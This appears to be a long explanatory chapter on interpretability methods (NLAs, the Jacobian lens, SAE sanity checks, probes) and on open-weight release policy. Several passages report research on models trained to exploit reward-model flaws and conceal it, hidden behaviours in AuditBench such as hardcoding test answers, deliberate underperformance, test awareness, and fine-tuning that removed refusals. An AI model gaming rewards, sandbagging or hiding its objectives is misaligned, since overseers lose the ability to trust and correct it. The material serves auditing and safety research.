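In the most convincing example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, a fault like the one the Qwen team studied. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model produced any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that the training data contained questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such data when they looked. The descriptions led them to the cause of the switching, while the Qwen team had used latents to find a way to reduce it.

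Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that a model treats a situation as a test without writing so. For each transcript, the researchers described activations at 50 random tokens of the model's answers, and counted the transcript if any of the descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's announcement gives these rates:

| Source of transcripts | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
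| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | Under 1% |

A transcript counts if any one of its 50 descriptions qualifies, so if one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be false alarms. The low rate on claude.ai suggests that such mistakes are much rarer, at least in ordinary conversations. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested also moved the rate in the expected direction. Still, 26% isn't the probability that the model "believes" it is in a test. In a blackmail scenario, this method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because most of the 50 tokens came from other parts of a long answer.

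The strictest test was an auditing game in which an AI agent had to work out why a model behaved oddly. Anthropic had trained the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about these flaws from synthetic documents describing an invented Oxford study. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

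The NLA clearly helped, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. SAEs didn't help reliably in any version of the game. They had latents for single quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the underlying motive. The result also depended on the layer, since an NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model produced no mention of the scoring system. Agents that could search the synthetic documents did well without the NLA.

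### Fluent and wrong

The verbaliser is a language model, so it can make things up. One description for the rabbit couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

Claims about the prompt are easy to check, but there is no text to check claims about what the model is planning or hiding, which are the main reason to use an NLA. The verbaliser might also infer something that the activation doesn't contain. Given an activation that represents a suspicious request, it could describe a plan to refuse because such plans usually follow such requests, even if the activation contained no plan.

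Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured which claims about the prompt were reliable. Claims about broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were right more often than claims that appeared once. On average, removing a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this can't settle whether a particular claim is true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

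A user should therefore treat a description as a suggestion about what to test. In one case, Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the answer to a sum although a tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out its own answer beforehand and gone back to it. The researchers then drew an attribution graph, which showed the same thing.

A related tool, the activation oracle, answers a specific question about an activation, such as which language the text is in. This is useful when the user already has a hypothesis, but the question can suggest an answer. In Anthropic's tests, rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10%. An NLA gets no question, so an unexpected mention of Russian in its output is better evidence than the same answer from an oracle.

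### Using an NLA on an open model

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the Claude experiments, but Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for several open models. Lin and Chanin host two of these NLAs on Neuronpedia, for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B and layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B, both chat versions. Each user can make 120 API requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, or 1,920 activations in total, which is enough for a few short conversations. A Hacker News comment on the release also lists downloads for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, which would suit smaller machines.

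Training a new one takes a lot of compute. The main training stage for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 580 GPU-hours, and covered a single layer. Using one is also slow, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

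The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, is a much simpler tool. It improves on the older logit lens, which takes an activation from the middle of the model and multiplies it by W_U, the matrix that normally turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. This relies on a direction meaning the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end. In early layers it often doesn't, and the resulting words make no sense.

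Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by measuring how a small change in the middle of the model affects the end:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at the same token or a later one. The derivative is a matrix showing how much each number at the end changes when each number in the middle changes slightly. They average it over token positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

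lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

As an illustration, suppose the stream is two numbers wide, the token "Paris" reads the first number and "France" reads the second. An activation in the middle of the model is (1, 2). The logit lens gives Paris a score of 1 and France 2. But if the later layers on average swap the two numbers, J_ℓh_ℓ is (2, 1), and the Jacobian lens puts Paris first. (This leaves out the rescaling step.)

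Averaging is important because the derivative on a single prompt would mix up what an activation generally means with how the model happens to use it there. After averaging, the top words are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

### What the lens shows

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but while it did, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the prompt or the answer. On fabricated search results, the lens's top words included "fake" and "injection". When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7.

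To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped one for another. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model answered that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. So the lens finds representations that the model uses to answer questions and reason in steps, but the model can write fluent Spanish without the "Spanish" direction.

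That also limits what the lens can find. Its directions account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. Routine information, such as the number of characters in a line, usually doesn't appear unless the task requires it. The basic version has only one direction per token, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write. Readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise, and in the last few layers the lens just shows the next token.

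It's also easy to read too much into a single word. "Panic" at the top of the list means the activation makes the model more likely to output "panic", which could happen because the input describes someone else's panic. The paper compares these representations to a theory of consciousness in the human brain, but takes no position on whether models have experiences. Readers can use the lens without accepting the comparison.

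The lens is easy to try on an open model. At a width of 2,560, the matrix for one layer has 6.6 million numbers, less than a tenth as many as the narrowest Gemma Scope 2 dictionary for that width. Neuronpedia shows readings for several open models, and announced an improved version in October 2026. Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small reproduction. Nanda's part of the outside commentary includes a replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. The NLA results have had less independent checking.

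### Which one to use

| | Neurons | Natural language autoencoder | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | A number for each neuron, with a description if someone has written one | A few paragraphs about one activation | A ranked list of words for one activation |
| Cost to set up | None for the activations; AI agents' time for the descriptions | About 580 GPU-hours for one layer of a 27-billion-parameter model | Gradients from 1,000 prompts |
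| Cost to use | One run of the model | About 500 generated tokens per activation | Two matrix multiplications per activation |
| Covers | Every MLP, but weak activations poorly | One layer, and in principle anything that English can express | Most layers, but mainly single-word concepts |
| Ease of checking | Good: test on new text, or remove the neuron | Poor for claims about plans and motives | Fairly good: the formula gives the same words every time, and one can swap directions |

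The lens is the quickest way to start checking whether Gemma represents an email as a scam. If "scam" or "fraud" ranks high at the last token before the reply, but not on genuine emails about the same subject, the user has a direction to test. If neither word ranks high, the model may still represent the scam in another form.

An NLA is worth the extra compute when the user doesn't know what to look for. If Gemma warns about an invoice that looks ordinary, a description might mention an odd sender address that the user hadn't noticed. Using an NLA would mean moving from the 4-billion-parameter model to the 27-billion one that Neuronpedia hosts. Neither tool is good for screening a hundred thousand emails. A neuron or a latent is more practical for that, because it gives a number at every token and the user can use labelled examples to set a threshold.

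## Checking a finding against random and simpler methods

Suppose a latent in Gemma 3 4B fires on most scam emails and few genuine ones, has a sensible label, and makes the model warn users more often when amplified. This isn't enough to show that the model has a concept of a scam and the dictionary has found it. The latent might just respond to the word "urgent", or any dictionary of that size might contain something that tracks scams about as well. A plain classifier might also detect scams better. Researchers have tested dictionaries against all of these possibilities, and the results are a good reason to run the same checks before publishing a finding.

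### Models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that latents from a model with random weights are often not much harder to label than a trained model's, even though random weights contain no information about language. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then labelled 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with highlighted tokens.

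In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The test can produce low scores, though. When the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even repeated ones, the labels did little better than guessing.

This likely happens because text has plenty of structure before any model processes it. For example, even a random network turns the rare word "dashboard" into a fairly consistent pattern that an SAE can pick up. The label "the word dashboard" would then be correct and score well, but it would not be evidence of anything the model learned in training.

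The number of different tokens each latent fired on did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 for a latent that fires on only one token and ln 4, about 1.39, for one that fires equally on four. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models and stayed low in random ones. A well-scoring label that covers many different words is therefore better evidence of learning than one that covers a single word.

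Random models don't always match trained ones. Label scores were relatively low for random versions of the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between random and trained one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess games in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

### Dictionaries with random parts

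Another control keeps the trained model and randomises part of the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using dictionaries of 73,728 latents for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained everything else. In another they instead fixed the encoder's directions, which largely determine when each latent fires. In a third, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

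The table gives the results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160. In the probing test, a classifier tries to recognise a concept from a single latent, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing test, RAVEL from SAEBench, measures whether an edit can change one fact without changing related ones.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
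| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Label scores were also close, averaging 0.88 for the dictionary with a near-random decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" trained dictionaries, and that good scores on these tests can't show that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

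The conclusion is right, but "match" is too strong because the headline comparison uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did well on all of them. With five latents instead of one, the trained dictionary's probing score rose to 0.85, while the best baseline reached 0.80. Across three layers in two models, trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

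The near-random decoder also leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction made of 0.8 parts random vector and 0.6 parts true feature satisfies the rule and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, while two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. In every version, training could freely adjust the other half of the dictionary, so a latent with a random decoder direction, for example, can still learn to fire on something sensible.

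A probing accuracy of 0.72 is only slightly above the 0.69 that a dictionary with random directions gets. The random dictionary scores this high partly because, with 73,728 latents to select from, some will track almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover the right features on synthetic activations, where the true features are known. They built the activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Features may be easier to recover in a real model, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions is more crowded than 160 in Gemma's 2,304. The result is still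 a warning for anyone looking for a rare behaviour, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the rare features.

### Training the dictionary again

Two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starts can share fewer than half their latents, though one might expect a latent that corresponds to something in the model to appear in both. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two such dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% were shared for a dictionary of about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, and 30% for one of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match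 in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents had excellent labels, so a good label doesn't show that a latent would appear again. One of these latents fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.87.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This figure and the match of under 4% that Borobia and colleagues found come from different models, dictionary widths and matching rules. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries get wider and rises with longer training, so no single percentage applies to every public dictionary.

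The average also hides a split. Most of the GPT-2 latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none, and the two groups behaved differently:

- Stable latents fired more than twice as often, on 0.44% of tokens against 0.18%.
- Deleting stable latents did much more damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable ones to allow for the difference in firing.
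- The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. From the label alone, GPT-5 could tell which group a latent belonged to 88% of the time.

Unstable latents aren't simply noise, though. Gerasimov and colleagues found that those from different runs lie in much the same region of activation space, but that each run divides the region up differently. In three dimensions, for example, one run might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). The directions within each set are perpendicular, and each set spans the whole space. But the highest cosine similarity between latents from different sets is 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 would count none as shared.

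This supports the argument by Leask and colleagues (2025) that SAE latents are not canonical units, meaning they are not the one correct set of parts into which a model's activations divide. They found that latents change with the size of the dictionary, and that another SAE can break a latent down into more specific ones. Xiao and Wilson likewise got different latents from the same information by rescaling it. If no such set exists, it's a mistake to count a model's features by counting latents, or to conclude that a model has no concept of fraud because one dictionary has no latent for it. A latent can still be useful even if another dictionary would divide the activations differently.

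Most people who use a public dictionary can't train 96 more, but they can look for the same direction in another dictionary for the same layer. The two dictionaries need independent starting points. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope used the same random seed, so agreement within that suite is weaker evidence than it looks. The chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 started as copies of the base ones, so agreement between a chat dictionary and its base version is also weak evidence.

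### Words that travel with the concept

A common way to find a latent for some behaviour is to compare texts with and without it and pick the latents whose activations differ most. Texts with step-by-step reasoning also contain words such as "wait" and "therefore", so this method may just find latents for those words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, mainly using Gemma 3 and a Llama model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

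1. They compared worked solutions with ordinary web text and kept the 100 latents that differed most in each setting.
2. For each latent, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web text.
3. They took up to 20 of the latents that this did not activate and had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one responded to. It then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and reworded real reasoning to try to silence it. It had up to ten rounds.

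When the researchers inserted tokens, between 45% and 90% of the latents activated, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Those figures include small effects and use the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. Between 23% and 66% of the latents showed large effects. None of the 248 latents that reached the last step passed it. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

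Ma and colleagues also explain why sparse training might favour cue words. Suppose an activation has a component of length 1 along the direction for "wait", and a reasoning component of total length 1 spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, 0.1 in each. With the older penalty on the sum of activations, the best code shrinks every component by a fixed amount and sets any component smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the cue component shrinks to 0.8 and the reasoning component disappears, although both started at the same length.

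None of the 248 latents passed, but the test was strict. A latent had to respond to reasoning in any wording and ignore everything that merely resembled it, while a strong language model searched for exceptions. Many useful detectors would fail that test. Ma and colleagues also accept that a model might represent reasoning across many latents, which their method couldn't detect. Still, the result counts heavily against claims that one particular latent *is* the model's reasoning when the only evidence is that the latent fires more on reasoning text.

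One response is to train dictionaries on whole passages instead of single tokens. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained SAEs on the averages. With the cue words removed, these dictionaries detected 66% of the passages in which a model abandoned one approach and tried another, while single-token dictionaries detected under 5%. The researchers were testing their own method, and on only one model, Qwen3.5-9B. A latent for a whole passage also can't show which token made the difference, so it would be a poor choice for an attribution graph.

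### Linear probes

When the user already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, the obvious alternative to a dictionary is a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to the examples. For the scam question, the user would record the activation at the end of each labelled email and fit 2,560 weights. The user can also train a probe on the latents, hoping that because latents are meaningful, the probe will be less likely to rely on accidents of the training examples.

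But encoding activations with a dictionary can only lose information. The three-colour dictionary from earlier turns both (1.2, 0.2) and (1.2, −0.2) into the code (1, 0, 0). No probe on the latents can tell these two activations apart, but a probe on the raw activations can, using the sign of the second number.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, compared probes on dictionary latents with probes on raw activations. They tested both on data that differed from the probes' training data, where a robust detector should have the clearest advantage. The eight datasets came from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues' *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The raw-activation probes did better on average in both Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Replacing 30% of the tokens with "..." while training the dictionary improved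 the latent-based probes by about 1.5% in Pythia and 2.4% in Gemma, but the raw-activation probes were still ahead. The dictionaries had only 4,096 latents and an L0 of 20, so probes on a larger dictionary might have done better.

A probe can also learn cue words. If every scam in the training set contains "urgent", the probe will use that word, so it needs the same tests with inserted and reworded text as a latent does.

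### Why Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 anyway

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already published negative results on SAEs in March 2025. According to Narayanaswamy and colleagues, probes on SAE latents did worse than probes on raw activations and failed to generalise to unfamiliar data. The team also announced in the title of its post that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. Nine months later, the team released Gemma Scope 2, probably the largest public suite of dictionaries.

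In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team acknowledges that it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" and hopes the release will still be useful to others. The two decisions are compatible because outsiders could benefit from a good set of existing SAEs even if trying to improve SAEs isn't the best use of the team's own time.

The uses the team recommends also don't depend on outperforming a probe. It suggests using the residual-stream dictionaries to find latents connected with a behaviour, or to analyse a direction already found by a supervised method such as a probe. It recommends the transcoders for attribution graphs, which a probe can't produce.

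### Looking for something unknown

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that comparisons with probes overlook the purpose of a dictionary, which is to supply a list of candidate features when researchers don't yet know what to look for. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to choose its target in advance. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, found the toxic persona latent without first training a probe for it.

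The best test of this reply on open models is an audit, in which an investigator has to work out what someone has secretly trained a model to do. In the original 2025 audit, three of four human teams found the hidden objective. Later that year, other researchers made the audit repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to a wider range of behaviours and released 56 modified versions of Llama 3.3 70B to test it on.

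Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. The researchers trained each behaviour in using either example conversations or synthetic documents describing it. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour, using one of two methods. The stronger method, KTO, also penalised answers that revealed it.

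The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. There were 16 runs for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts: the model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
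| User sampling with varied prompts: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts: the tool writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Any of those three, with the agent writing its own inputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads activations. They worked because a second language model wrote many different inputs and ran them all. Sheshadri and colleagues report "little benefit" from SAEs on every type of model. The five tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On the models with KTO training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

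SAEs did help in one case. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, because the agent saw latents related to AI governance and criticism of government and asked follow-up questions. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time in a single model, but the researchers tried the tool on 56 models, which makes a chance result more likely. The agent found the same behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the prompting tools.

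The agent was part of the problem. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected answers, the latents related to input and output formats in programming competitions. The agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour, which a more capable investigator might have identified from the same latents. The tool also relied on a Goodfire dictionary trained on the original Llama, and it read one layer on 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that appears only in unusual conversations might not have activated any relevant latents.

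Dictionaries can suggest things nobody thought to look for, but in this test their suggestions were seldom good enough to help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audits of a Claude model had similar results. Access to internals can still help, though. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which an agent compared activations from before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. They also cite an audit in which chatting with models wasn't enough to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

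### A checklist

These checks use the scam latent as the example and are listed roughly in order of increasing compute. Each of the last two requires training a new dictionary, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one data-centre GPU.

| Check | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Ask the model whether each email is a scam. For steering, compare with a written instruction, which won in AxBench. | The result didn't need access to the model's internals |
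| Insert the latent's strongest tokens into genuine emails. If it fires, it fails. | The latent detects a cue word |
| Reword scams to remove those tokens and keep the meaning. If it goes silent, it fails. | The latent misses scams with unfamiliar wording |
| Score the latent on emails that played no part in choosing it. | One of thousands of latents fitted the sample by luck |
| Repeat on a different kind of message, such as texts. | The latent works only on data like the original sample |
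| Train a linear probe on the same activations and examples. | The dictionary has lost information that the model has |
| Look for the latent's direction in a dictionary trained from another seed. | The latent depends on one training run |
| Train a dictionary with fixed random decoder directions and choose its best latent the same way. | Any large dictionary would have scored as well |
| Train a dictionary on a copy of the model with random weights and do the same. | The latent reflects patterns in the text, and the model needn't have learned anything |

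## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

A researcher has to run a model to ablate a latent, fit a probe or train a dictionary from another seed. Researchers who don't work for the model's developer can usually do this only if the developer has published the weights.

A company's API, which lets other people's programs use its model, returns text and sometimes the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. It normally doesn't return activations or let the user change them. Experiments are also hard to repeat exactly, because the company can change the model, or the instructions it adds to each prompt, without telling anyone. A saved copy of the weights will give the same activations next year as today, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Once a company retires a closed model, outsiders can't run any more experiments on it, but people are still studying GPT-2,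 whose weights OpenAI released in 2019.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives guidance on whether to publish a model's weights. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, published it in November 2026. It counts interpretability among the kinds of research that can need the weights themselves, but notes that they aren't enough to repeat a model's training, which also takes the data and code.

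Open weights have practical uses outside research. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026. Safeguards on leading closed models had blocked the company's reverse engineering by misclassifying it as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

The main drawback of publishing is that the developer can't undo it, because deleting the original file doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded. The developer also can't see how people use those copies. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and said it had banned and reported the accounts. A developer has no accounts to ban when people run its model on their own machines. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards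 the developer added in training and pass the altered copy to people who couldn't have made it themselves. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can offer a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

Tse and colleagues note that people have also misused closed models through their ordinary interfaces, and monitoring only helps if the company does it well. But the company can at least close an account or withdraw the model.

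### Marginal risk

People usually judge the dangers of releasing a model's weights by marginal risk, which is the harm that the release makes possible or easier beyond what people can already do with other models, search engines and textbooks.

Suppose a developer is about to publish a general-purpose model with a billion parameters. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can already download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, which are far more capable, so the new model would add almost nothing to the risk, even without safeguards. Researchers would gain a model they can study on a laptop.

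Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a much harder case. It came close to the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). An open model that near the frontier has few open rivals, so the alternatives are mostly closed models, which come with monitoring and refusals. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that's right, such a release gives people unsupervised access to capabilities that were available only under supervision a few months earlier.

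The size of these models limits who can run them, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest ones to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They recommend basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses every closed one would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below the best would need only simplified tests.

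Marginal risk is a poor guide if developers assess each release separately and never consider the total increase. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a test of some dangerous skill, and every developer feels free to publish anything that adds no more than 3 points. After ten releases, the score could be 70%. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, for the same concern. OpenAI's researchers raised it about their own release a year earlier. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), says developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. In practice, that means setting a fixed limit on capability that applies whatever else is available.

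The case for publishing small models also depends on their staying weak. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues, even small open models could reach the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A laptop-sized model at that level would add risk even if larger open models could do the same, because many more people could run it. The case for publishing may already fail for a small model trained specifically on hazardous material, since it assumes a general-purpose model.

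These considerations are easier to reason about than to measure. Tse and colleagues say most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with the existing alternatives. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the extra risk of open models over closed ones as an unresolved question.

### The argument over Kimi K3

The release of Kimi K3 started a dispute about whether the United States should restrict open models, particularly Chinese ones. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which is on Microsoft's site. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), but Anthropic did not. CBS News counted more than 70 companies, and an August copy of the letter lists over 200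 signatories, including Goodfire and EleutherAI.

The signatories accept that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that the benefits justify this, because open models let small organisations build on advanced AI, keep their data private and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also say that outside researchers can find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, and that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use.

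Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt, presumably including nearly every model a student might train for interpretability research.

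Amodei disagrees with the letter about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against the virus would take years. Hugging Face's experience is some evidence for the letter's view in cybersecurity, where defenders can sometimes respond within days. It is little evidence about biology, so whether wide access favours defenders probably depends on the danger.

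Defenders of open models often compare them to open-source software, where many people can find and fix flaws. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation made this argument at a conference in Lisbon. The comparison works for a business that wants to secure its own system, but not for deliberate misuse, because someone using a model to do harm has no reason to install a safer version.

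The letter's claim about safety research is stronger, but the interpretability work that supports it mostly didn't need frontier models. The replications of the persona features used models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and AuditBench used one with 70 billion. A rule that required testing only for the most capable models would not affect most of this research, though it could delay work on behaviours that appear only in frontier models.

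Both sides have financial interests. Closed-model companies face cheaper open competitors, and many signatories sell access to open models or build products on them. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter.

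The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious than the letter. As Tse and colleagues summarise it, the benefits of open weights "may" outweigh the additional risk.

On 4 August, US officials told companies that voluntary pre-release testing would not cover open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the same day that open-source AI had a "tremendous role". CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) describes the exemption as applying "at least for now", and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that open models could face review later if their capabilities jump. Exempting every open model fits the marginal-risk argument badly, because the exemption covers a model like Kimi K3 as well as a 1-billion-parameter one.

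Canada's 2026 national AI strategy also favours openness, partly for reasons of cost and competition. The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) says the strategy presents open-source AI as an alternative to relying on a small number of proprietary systems.

### Testing the worst case

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled adversary could make it. Testing only the release version would have been misleading. That version scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge of the subject.

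Wallace and colleagues therefore trained copies of the larger gpt-oss model, which has 120 billion parameters, to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary who had technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They then compared the copies with other open models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High.

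In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

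OpenAI concluded that the marginal risk was small, which contributed to its decision to publish. If anything, the comparison overstated gpt-oss's relative risk, since the other open models didn't get the same training and might have been more dangerous with it. The absolute results are less reassuring. Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and used simple tools, so a determined adversary might get more out of the model. The tests also measured steps towards an attack, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, so the scores are only indirect evidence about real attacks.

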